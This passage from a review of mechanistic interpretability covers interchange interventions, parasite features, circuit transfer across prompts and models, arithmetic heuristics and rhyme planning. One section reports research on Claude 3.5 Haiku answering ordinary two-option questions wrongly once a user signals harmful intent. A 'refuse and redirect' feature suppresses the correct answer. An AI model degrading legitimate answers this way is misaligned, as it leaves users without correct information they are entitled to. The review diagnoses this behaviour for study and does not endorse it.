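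In these experiments, the high-level model fitted even networks that could not solve the task. The task was indirect object identification (IOI), and the networks were Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The high-level model has a variable that records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, which determines its answer. With a small reversible neural network as the map, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent on untrained models with random weights. The same kind of map also fitted the two smallest models after training, although they had never learned the task.

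More flexible maps can also remove differences between layers that seemed informative. In a small network for the equality task, rotations found the algorithm's variables easily in the first two layers but much less well in the third, which suggested where the network was using them. With flexible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers. A flexible map scored over 80 per cent even when the network was untrained.

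The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that training can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map for IOI on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned about particular names, so it doesn't explain how the model handles names in general. It did generalise to new sentences containing names from the training set, so an ordinary split into training and test sentences would not have exposed the problem.

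### Joining two unrelated directions

Restricting the map to linear functions rules out lookup tables but leaves a simpler problem, which Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Parasite Features*. In "the man next to the counter is" and "the woman next to the counter is", the subject's gender doesn't affect the verb, and a competent language model shouldn't act as if it did. But the model needs to represent gender to choose between "he" and "she", and it also has some direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A swap can connect the two, making gender appear to control the verb.

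In an invented example, the first coordinate is gender, −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine. The second controls the verb, which is singular if the coordinate is negative and plural if it is positive. "Man" is (−1, −1) and "woman" is (1, −1). A linear map can read a difference along one direction, r, and write the change along another, w:

h′ = h(base) + [r · (h(source) − h(base))] w.

Let r be (1, 0) and w be (1, 1). Swapping from "woman" into "man" moves the activity from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), so the verb becomes plural. Swapping from "man" into "woman" moves it to (−1, −3), so the verb stays singular. These swaps make it look as if gender controls the verb, although the network never uses gender to choose the verb.

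Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They proved that a linear map can produce one whenever one direction separates the inputs, another controls the output, and inputs of the same kind lie close enough together. Rotations are more limited because they read and write along the same direction, so they cannot amplify a difference. In the example, a rotation along the diagonal can move "man" only as far as (0, 0), on the border between singular and plural. If the genders lay at −3 and 3, the same rotation would make the verb plural. Sutter and colleagues also proved that rotations can produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

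The gender–verb feature in Pythia-1B was found using a rotation followed by an adjustment to just two coordinates. It had a strong effect on sentences kept out of training. This more flexible map worked better than a rotation alone in both Pythia-1B and Qwen2-1.5B, but in GPT-2 Medium a rotation did about as well, so the problem also occurs with ordinary maps.

The researchers' second case is more worrying than the first because its hypothesis is plausible, whereas nobody is likely to believe that gender sets the number of a verb. To add 27 and 64, a model might record that the last digits sum to more than 9 and carry 1 to the tens. If it does, swapping in the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes this carry variable. Rotations had failed to find it in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded.

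Further tests suggested that the success was spurious. If the two coordinates held a carry, swapping them should change the answer only by 10. But the researchers could train the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6 per cent accuracy for each. Removing the two coordinates from the model's activity lowered its accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Other components might have compensated for the loss, so this result alone would not rule out that the coordinates held a carry. The model may still represent a carry in some form that these maps cannot capture.

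As another check, the researchers moved prompts to points all over the plane formed by the two coordinates and plotted how the output changed. For genuine agreement between subject and verb, singular prompts lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural prompts in the region that produces plural ones. In the two parasitic cases, the prompts differed along one diagonal while the output changed along the other, so ordinary differences between the prompts did not move them towards the outputs that the variable was supposed to control.

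Parasite features are harder to defend than the cases that Makelov and colleagues described. The model uses the gender direction elsewhere, and the direction that controls the verb can be active in normal use, so a search for ignored or inactive directions could miss both. Parasite features are faulty because they join two things that the model keeps separate, so Wu and colleagues' argument that overlap with ignored directions is harmless doesn't defend them either.

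### Many explanations of one network

Even if an algorithm gets a perfect score with no parasite features, another algorithm might fit just as well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether this happens in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or by checking separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1.

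The researchers first tested every circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. For each one, they listed the logic gates, such as AND and OR, that each neuron's activity could consistently represent. This gave an average of about 536 complete interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They then started with two algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

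As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and preferring the smallest circuit didn't narrow the explanations to one.

XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, ignoring the noise the researchers added, so there are few chances to tell hypotheses apart. Networks they trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. But the last few layers of a larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, still contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output. The exact counts are weak evidence about language models, but the problem does occur outside XOR. Two teams also had evidence that seemed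 to support different algorithms for group multiplication, which led to the rival readings.

Whether researchers need a unique explanation depends on their purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations can be equally good for predicting or controlling a network. But a researcher who claims that a network uses one algorithm and not another needs more than a high score for the first. They also have to find inputs on which the two algorithms make different predictions, as with the source (2, 5, 8) above, and test both.

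### Making the test harder to pass

The most direct way to prevent an alignment map from doing the task itself is to limit its flexibility. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, Sutter and colleagues found that the accuracy of rotations rose during training roughly as the model learned IOI, whereas their most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. This makes the rotation results more informative, although rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. But a rotation will miss a variable that the network encodes in a more complicated way, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled rule for choosing how much flexibility to allow. Reporting the accuracy of several maps, from simple to complex, at least shows readers how much the score depends on that choice.

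Tests on new inputs are necessary, but they can miss a false explanation, depending on how the inputs differ from the training data. Testing on new names exposed the flaw in the flexible IOI map, but testing on new words did not expose a parasite feature that Sutter and colleagues built for reviews such as "The movie was excellent and pleasant". They trained a map to make the topic, entertainment or food, control whether Llama 3.1 8B described the review as positive or negative. On nouns and adjectives that were absent from training, swapping the topic still made the intended verdict about 37 times more probable relative to the other one. The map had learned something general about the model's activity, but not how the model judges reviews.

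An untrained copy of the network makes a good control. If the same search scores 100 per cent there, a score of 100 per cent on the trained network is no evidence of a learned algorithm. Earlier studies sometimes found scores above chance on random networks even with simple maps, so this control is worth running for rotations too. Researchers can also run the search with an algorithm they know to be absurd, such as a carry that adds 3 to the answer. This second control is particularly useful for parasite features because it uses the trained model, which contains all the directions that a map might join. If the absurd algorithm scores as well as the serious one, the serious one has not passed a meaningful test.

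### Finding the inputs on which a hypothesis holds

Many hypotheses score somewhere between chance and 100 per cent, and the average doesn't reveal whether they are slightly wrong everywhere or right about some inputs and wrong about others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use the individual swaps to find out. Their method has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
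2. Find a candidate location for the variable, for example with DAS.
3. Draw a graph with a point for each input, and connect two inputs if swapping in both directions gives the predicted outputs. Search for a large group in which at least 98 per cent of pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group, and see what distinguishes them.

The researchers demonstrated the method on a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are simple comparisons between tokens. They began with a deliberately crude hypothesis that one location in layer 7 holds the final answer, which scored about 78 per cent. The graph split into inputs for which "A and B" was false and inputs for which it was true. When "A and B" is false, the final answer is the same as C, so the location evidently held C. They then added "A and B"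 to the high-level model as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which led them to A. They concluded that the model follows the formula as written rather than the equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)".

Some groups score high for trivial reasons. Whenever "A and B" is true, the final answer is true whatever C is, so swapping the answer between two such inputs should change nothing. A location that held no relevant information would also pass.

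Li and colleagues looked in Llama 3.1 8B for a set of directions that represents the language spoken in a city, separately from its country, continent and time zone. Accuracy was 14.3 per cent overall, but about 98 per cent when both cities were in the same English-speaking or Spanish-speaking group. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as English, which would also happen if the swap had no effect. The 98 per cent is therefore not evidence that the directions represent language, and the researchers rightly treated the result as a sign of failure.

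Their result on Gemma-2-2B-Instruct is more informative because the variable changes within the group. The prompt lists ten people, each filling a container with a drink, then asks, for example, who filled a cup. The hypothesis is that the model finds the relevant item's position in the list, then retrieves the name at that position. Only 24 per cent of pairs passed in both directions. The method separated questions about the first three items and the last one, where the hypothesis worked well, from questions about the middle six, where it mostly failed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found this pattern by examining each position, whereas this method found it from the graph.

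A simple rule based on position also worked on new prompts. Among the prompts it selected, 81 per cent of pairs passed in both directions. A classifier that used features from a sparse autoencoder raised this to 97 per cent, though its rule is harder to describe. Testing the classifier on new prompts matters because a researcher who is free to discard failures can make almost any hypothesis look good on the remaining inputs.

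The method still depends on someone proposing a variable to look for, and Li and colleagues tested it mainly on hypotheses about one variable at a time. With several interacting variables, errors may accumulate until no large group passes. The method also doesn't explain how Gemma handles questions about the middle of the list. Researchers would still need to find out whether Gemma uses a less precise version of the same positional method there or a different mechanism.

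## How far an explanation carries to new inputs, tasks and models

Gemma seemed to use position to find names at the ends of a list, but not in the middle. Many explanations have similar limits, which researchers find by testing the same explanation on other prompts, tasks and networks.

### Other prompts for the same task

A circuit search averages its scores over all the prompts it receives, so it returns one circuit even if the model handles some prompts differently from others. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by mixing two tasks on purpose. One was addition. The other was entity tracking, in which the prompt lists the object in each of several boxes and the model has to name the one in a particular box. They searched Llama 3.1 8B with EAP-IG, the gradient method that averages over blended prompts, and kept the top 5 per cent of edges. The circuits had these faithfulness scores on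 new prompts:

| Prompts used in the search | Addition | Entity tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity tracking only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found on a mix of addition and entity-tracking prompts scores at least as well as the two single-task circuits, although neither of those works on the other's task. About 28 per cent of its edges are in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-tracking circuit, and 2 per cent in neither. The mixed circuit is therefore largely the two single-task circuits joined together, but a researcher who thought all the prompts were of one kind could not tell this from its score.

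The same thing can happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the complexity or the subject matter. For indirect object identification (IOI), for example, they used three people instead of two, or single letters instead of names. To see whether a circuit found on variant i also works on variant j, they computed

shortfall(i → j) = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ),

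where f(C, D) is the faithfulness of circuit C on the prompts D. They counted a transfer as failed if the shortfall was larger than sampling noise could explain. Of the 136 pairs they tested in three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither.

The strongest evidence that a model handles two variants differently comes from the seven pairs whose circuits failed to transfer in either direction, four on IOI and three on entity tracking. One-way transfer is harder to interpret. In Llama, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but a circuit for two numbers did not work for three. The longer sum may need everything the shorter one does and something more. On a task that involves continuing a repeated sequence, circuits transferred both ways for all nine pairs, so changing the prompts doesn't always change the circuit.

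In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit for questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60 to 76 per cent of their combined edges, and this overlap fell steadily with distance, to 41 per cent for the first and eighth positions. Circuits also transferred less well to more distant positions, so there may be no sharp boundary between one mechanism and another.

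To keep a search from merging mechanisms, Rai and colleagues sort the prompts beforehand:

1. They score every edge separately for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, they mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 per cent of the total score, and compress this pattern into 20 numbers.
3. They use a clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar numbers.
4. They search for a separate circuit in each group.

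When the prompts came from a mix of tasks, the method produced groups that each contained prompts from only one task. For the seven pairs of variants that had failed in both directions, at least 87 per cent of the prompts ended up in groups dominated by their own variant, compared with 50 per cent for random groups. In four of the seven pairs, different groups' circuits clearly worked on different variants, compared with two pairs for random groups.

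For the other pairs of variants, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. The researchers also specified how many groups to form within each task, which they would not know for an unfamiliar behaviour. They treat the groups as hypotheses, which seems right, and anyone who uses the method should also compare its groups with random ones.

### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Sorting prompts works best if the model has a few mechanisms that are easy to tell apart, which may not be the case for arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B answers prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96. A few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the final position, and MLP blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of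 these blocks were enough.

The researchers plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and saw simple patterns. One neuron was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to a property of one operand, such as whether it was even. No single neuron identifies the answer, but their contributions add up. As an invented example, suppose one neuron raises the logits of answers from 150 to 180, another those of answers ending in 8, and a third those of answers from 140 to 160. Only 158, the right answer to 226 − 68, has its logit raised by all three.

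Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They assigned a neuron to a rule if the prompts that most activated the neuron matched the prompts covered by the rule closely enough. This method classified 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. Ablating all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts the rule covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and lowered it less on other prompts. The model could still answer many of the covered prompts because other rules also supported the right answer and some neurons did not respond to every prompt their rule covered.

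In a second test, the researchers worked out which rules covered a given prompt, then ablated the neurons for those rules. This did much more damage than ablating the same number of neurons for other rules. We can therefore use the rules to predict which neurons the model needs for a particular sum, although no single rule describes how it adds.

These rules are less useful for predicting mistakes. Prompts the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than prompts it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. Predicting mistakes therefore requires knowing how strongly a rule's neurons respond, as well as whether the rule applies.

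The researchers chose the categories by eye, so a different set might describe the neurons better. The models they studied also read a number such as 226 as one token. A model that reads one digit at a time might use a method closer to the one children learn at school.

These results can be reconciled with those of Rai and colleagues. All five of their pairs of addition variants transferred in at least one direction, but this doesn't establish a common method. Their circuits consisted of heads and whole MLP blocks, and two sums can use the same block while depending on different neurons inside it.

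### Other tasks

Li and Subramani found that the size of the units also affects whether a circuit is specific to its task. The table compares their results for EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP) across six tasks and five models. Reuse is the median share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the circuit for the whole task. The specificity gap is how many more percentage points of accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated than when another task's circuit is ablated.

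| Units | Search method | Reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

In Gemma 2 2B, features from sparse autoencoders were about as specific as neurons. They were only slightly more consistent than neurons, and recurred less often than heads and blocks.

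Li and Subramani also checked whether each circuit had a specialised part as well as the shared one. For every pair of tasks, they ablated the components the two circuits shared and, separately, those found in only one. On five of the six tasks, the shared components mattered most, and ablating the exclusive ones damaged other tasks about as much as their own. Ablating the components exclusive to the addition circuit, however, removed 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks.

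In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the beginning-of-text token. A component like that may be necessary for a task without doing anything specific to that task.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) give a more encouraging example in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They first found much the same IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2 Small. They then gave the model descriptions of three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of one. In both tasks, the model has to choose between words in the prompt and copy one. Of the 32 most important heads across the two tasks, 25 were important for both.

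The main difference was in how the model chose the word. On IOI, inhibition heads steered the name-copying heads away from the repeated name. On the colour task, other heads collected information about the object and directed the copying heads to its colour. When the researchers blocked these heads from reading the question, accuracy fell to 35 per cent, about the same as guessing among the three colours. Blocking randomly chosen heads had no such effect.

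Even without this interference, the model was right only 49.6 per cent of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. Merullo and colleagues made three of these heads attend only to the wrong colours, and did the same with a head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. This raised accuracy to 93.7 per cent and caused no new mistakes.

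The researchers had to know the answer to make this change, so it is not a practical way to improve the model. The rise in accuracy is also only partly evidence of a shared mechanism, because the fourth head can lower the wrong colours' logits directly, and changing it alone raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent. Changing only the inhibition heads gave better evidence. Accuracy rose to 81.5 per cent, and the copying heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed more to the right answer, as expected from the IOI circuit.

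Li and Subramani object that studies of this kind treat shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm, when the components may be necessary for everything. This is a good reason not to rely on the figure of 25 out of 32, but a weaker objection to the intervention, which tested how one group of heads affects another. The two studies also counted different components. Merullo and colleagues left MLP blocks out of their circuits, and those blocks make up most of the overlap that Li and Subramani found.

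### Other sizes and stages of training

If a circuit in a large model also exists in a small one, researchers can study it in the small one, where the work is easier. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tested this in the Pythia models, which were saved throughout their training on 300 billion tokens. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for four simple tasks, including IOI and greater-than, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

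Models of different sizes mostly learned the tasks after similar amounts of text. Induction heads appeared after about 2 billion tokens, and name movers after 2 to 8 billion, around the time the models learned IOI. Later in training, some heads stopped performing their original function, but the model could still do the task. In Pythia-160M, different heads took over, but the overall IOI algorithm stayed the same. The algorithm was also similar in models of very different sizes, although larger models had larger circuits.

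A description such as "some heads copy the name that the others have not suppressed" therefore generalizes much better across models than a list of head numbers. But the roles can also change between model families. In GPT-2 small, heads that lower the logits of names already in the prompt work against the right answer to IOI, whereas similar heads in Pythia help because they mainly lower the logit of the repeated name.

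Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B through training and found that prompts for the same task shared the most heads and blocks during the first 32 billion tokens, and fewer later.

Researchers cannot study a small model in place of a large one if the small model lacks the ability they want to explain. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. Chinchilla chose the right letter for 68 per cent of questions, while a version with 7 billion parameters did so for 26 per cent, about the same as guessing. The smaller model did somewhat better when scored on the text of the answers, so part of its difficulty was connecting an answer to its letter.

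The usual methods worked on the large model. Together, 45 heads and MLP blocks accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter. The most interesting were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter beside the right answer and raise its logit. For ordinary questions, reducing a head's queries, keys and values to three dimensions each preserved its performance.

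Researchers studying how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions thought that the queries and keys of certain attention heads represented an item's place in a list, such as "the third option". If so, the heads should work just as well when random letters replace A, B, C and D, but the description only partly explained their behaviour in that test. Finding the components in a large model was easier than describing them in a way that held for slightly different prompts. The study also did not explain how Chinchilla determines which answer is correct.

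### Rhyme planning in other models

In the attribution-graph study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, changing features at the line break changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. At least five later studies have looked for something similar in open models. Their conclusions differ, partly because they test for different things.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) used a strict test for planning in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. A feature counts as part of a plan if it promotes a later word and if suppressing it early changes the next token, changes something in between, and removes the later word from the text. They gave Gemma 2 2B the same first line that had been given to Claude, about a man who saw a carrot, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed the test. The features that promoted "habit" affected the answer only when the model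 was about to write that word.

The same model did show signs of planning on some programming problems. In one, it was writing code to sort a list by the second entry in each item. Just before it produced a comma, a feature was already promoting the "1" that would later select that entry. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the "1" never appeared. On other problems, and sometimes a few tokens later in the same one, the model showed no sign of planning.

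Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, concluded the opposite, that planning is universal. They studied 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For two rhyming sounds, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they subtracted a model's average activity on lines ending in one sound from its average activity on lines ending in the other. They then added 1.5 times this difference to the model's activity at one position in a new prompt. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, though less reliably in some of the models that were worst at rhyming.

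This intervention alone is weak evidence of planning, because it would also affect a model that uses the word it has to rhyme with only at the end of the second line. The researchers therefore removed the first line and the final rhyming word, and had the model complete the remaining text. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words of the second line had made that ending more likely. This is better evidence that the model prepares for the rhyme, though it does not show that the model has selected a particular word.

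*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* distinguishes two kinds of planning. In forward planning, a model's internal representation of a word or idea leads the model to produce it later. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words that come before that word or idea. Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters could do both in short phrases. After "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" helped the 14-billion-parameter model choose "an" instead of "a". Smaller models usually chose "a", but those with 4 and 8 billion parameters improved when the researchers strengthened similar features.

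On couplets, the larger Qwen models showed only forward planning. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, but the altered words before it in the second line did not themselves make that rhyme more likely. In this test, unlike the one by Maar and colleagues, the model could still use the first line when it chose the final word, which may have hidden a small contribution from the words in between. The paper suggests that models learn to plan separately for different tasks, so success with "an accountant" need not carry over to poetry.

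The studies agree more closely about the line break. Maar and colleagues could reliably change the rhyme there only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows why it is important to check probe results by intervening. Probes trained to predict the rhyme from activity at the line break worked well in the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. When Ma and Rui replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma 3 27B produced the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. The replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B, where replacing the activity at the last word did change the rhyme.

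In Gemma, the last word controlled the rhyme until around layer 30, after which the line break did. Five heads that attend from the line break to the last word carried most of the information. When Ma and Rui patched only the route through those heads, they got the other rhyme 57 per cent of the time. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between the models is large.

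In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for the same effect in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using publicly available transcoders. Injecting a feature for a new rhyme worked only near the end of the prompt, just before the model had to write the rhyming word. Random features also had most of their effect there, so the position alone is weak evidence about planning. When Jacopin injected a feature at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the new word almost always appeared at the start of the line and the rhyme stayed the same.

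Because the transcoders might have missed the features that represent a plan, Jacopin replaced all activity at the line break, in every layer, with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines switched to that rhyme, compared with 4 without the change. The line break evidently does not control the rhyme in these small models. It could still hold a copy of the rhyme information that has no effect as long as the model can read the last word directly. Jacopin treats the result as a limit on where the original finding applies, not a refutation of it.

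### Comparing networks without describing them

Deciding whether two models use the same algorithm normally requires working out what each one does. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to compare them without doing this. The method creates variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact. If two networks use the same algorithm, a variant of one should resemble variants of the other about as much as it resembles other variants of its own network.

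In each round, the method draws two variants of each network. For each network, it checks whether one variant is at least as close to the other variant of the same network as to a variant of the other network. Distance here depends on how well a linear transformation can convert one variant's activity into the other's. If the answer is yes s times in n rounds, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

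Each round has two comparisons. If the variants are indistinguishable, about half the answers are yes, so s is close to n and the score is close to 1. If each variant is always closer to its own network's, s is 2n and the score is 0. With 110 yes answers in 100 rounds, the score would be 0.9.

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on transformers that they had programmed to check whether ten numbers were a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the programs sorted the numbers and two counted them. Pairs of networks running the same program scored high. Pairs running different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01, so the score also seems to reflect how different two algorithms are.

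They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on IOI. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which fits the differences that Merullo and colleagues and Tigges and colleagues described. However, Pythia-160M scored unexpectedly high against GPT-2 medium, as did Pythia-410M against GPT-2 small, and they could not establish why. Models in the same family also share their training data and much of their design, which could make their activity similar even if their algorithms differed.

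Researchers still have to find the circuits before they can use the method, and a high score does not show what the shared algorithm is. The method is most useful for deciding whether an explanation of a small model is worth testing on a larger one.

### When an explanation fails to transfer

A failed transfer can mean that researchers chose the wrong unit or defined the task badly, or that the behaviour has no single mechanism. The faithfulness score doesn't distinguish between these cases, so researchers need further tests to tell them apart.

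If the unit is wrong, a different unit should do better on the same prompts. It should recur across prompts, and ablating it should damage its own task more than others. None of the units that Li and Subramani tried met both conditions. The search method is another possible cause. EAP-IG and RelP often return quite different circuits for the same task, so two studies can disagree about a circuit even when the model does the same thing in both. Running both methods on the same prompts, and directly patching the components they disagree about, would show whether the search method caused the disagreement. When the question is where the model stores some information, researchers can also replace all the activity at that position, as Ma and Rui and Jacopin did, which rules out a poor choice of features as the reason for a negative result.

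If the task is badly defined, dividing the prompts into groups should help. A circuit found on some of a group's prompts should work on the rest of that group and fail on other groups. The division should also do better than a random one and sort new prompts correctly. A badly defined task is a plausible explanation for the IOI variants that failed to transfer in both directions, because the model's edge scores separated them completely.

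If there is no single mechanism, each prompt will depend on several pieces, which other prompts use in different combinations. Repeatedly dividing the prompts will then not produce clean groups, and removing one piece will lower accuracy without destroying it. Arithmetic in Llama fits this description. Entity tracking may too, since transfer between list positions weakens gradually, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found three mechanisms that interact on that task. An explanation then has to state when each piece applies and how the pieces combine. Researchers can test the explanation by using it to predict which neurons a new prompt will need.

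Large units can hide such a collection of mechanisms, as the addition variants show. A circuit of heads and MLP blocks may transfer well between prompts that use different neurons inside those blocks. Researchers should therefore repeat a successful transfer test with smaller units before concluding that a model uses one mechanism.

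## What these explanations have been used for

An explanation that holds for only some prompts can still help someone predict or change what a model does on those prompts. But prompting, retraining and reading the model's output usually take much less work than tracing a circuit, so whether the explanation was worth finding depends on what the person could have done with those methods alone. Few studies fully compare the two approaches.

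### Removing a classifier's reliance on gender

One of the clearest practical uses comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Pythia-70M to tell from short biographies whether someone was a nurse or a professor. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting either profession or gender. A test on equal numbers of male and female nurses and professors showed that it had mostly learned gender.

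They then tried to repair the classifier without using any examples of male nurses or female professors. They estimated which sparse-autoencoder features most influenced the classifier and found a circuit of 67. A person looked at the texts that activated each feature and judged that 55 related to gender rather than profession. The researchers ablated those 55. In a second version, they also retrained the classifier on the same biased data with the features still ablated. The table gives accuracy on the balanced test. A gender score of 50 per cent means that the classifier's answers no longer reveal the person's gender.

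| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Limited to chosen profession words | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Gender features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Ablated and retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The second row shows a simpler method, in which the classifier can use only how closely the model's activity resembles words a person chose as relevant to the professions. The circuit did better here, but in the larger Gemma 2 2B, the simpler method beat ablation alone, and ablation followed by retraining did best.

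The choice of units probably mattered a great deal. A circuit of whole heads and MLP blocks would have worked poorly for this repair, because ablating the ones used for one task tends to damage other tasks about as much. As the last row of the table shows, anyone who can collect examples of male nurses and female professors can simply retrain the classifier. The circuit is useful when such examples are unavailable but a person can still recognise an irrelevant feature, which is easier for gender than for most of the things that might mislead a model.

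### Wrong answers under stated harmful intent

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used an explanation to diagnose a fault. They wrote 129 questions with two options each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly. When they began each question with a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. The model often picked the wrong option, but it did not refuse to answer.

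The researchers considered three explanations. The model might no longer represent the right answer as right. It might select the right answer as usual, but a later component might then reverse the choice. Or something might stop it from selecting the right answer in the first place.

They tested the first with a feature that normally marks the correct option. With the harmful sentence present, this feature was weaker overall, but in about 93 per cent of cases it was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one, so the model usually still represented the right answer. They tested the second by looking at the attention heads that normally attend to the correct option and carry its letter forward. These heads now often attended to the wrong option, which rules out a reversal that happens only after attention.

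For the third, they used the method that splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features. One feature stood out on the query side. The researchers called it "refuse and redirect" because in ordinary text it is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. It lowered attention to tokens where features for harmful content were active. In one head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The feature barely interacted with the one that marks correct answers, so it suppressed the right answer because of its harmful content rather than its correctness.

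Suppressing the refuse-and-redirect feature raised accuracy from 48.1 to 93 per cent. The researchers got the same result by suppressing it only in the queries of some heads in the middle layers, which is better evidence for the proposed route. The evidence for the harm feature's role is weaker. Strengthening that feature on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 per cent, but suppressing it on the correct option did not reliably restore accuracy. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may spread its assessment of harm over several features and layers. They also ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

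Deleting the harmful sentence also repairs the problem and gives a score of 100 per cent, so the study's value is in its diagnosis. Someone who saw only the answers could not tell whether the model had lost track of the facts or was deliberately choosing the wrong option. The evidence suggests the choice was not deliberate. A model that always withheld the right answer would score 0, but this one scored 48.1 per cent, which is close to guessing and fits the researchers' finding that the two options ended up with similar amounts of attention.

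The diagnosis also led the researchers to search for other features that interact with refuse-and-redirect in the same way. They found one for users listing medical symptoms, where the model tends to send people to a doctor. They saw a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a real one. The base model, before the training that turns it into an assistant, scored 100 per cent even with the harmful sentences, but the researchers don't know whether later training created the mechanism or repurposed an existing one. ADAG's analysis of harmful medical advice is a similar diagnosis, though the label on the important group of neurons seemed too narrow.

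### Checking written reasoning

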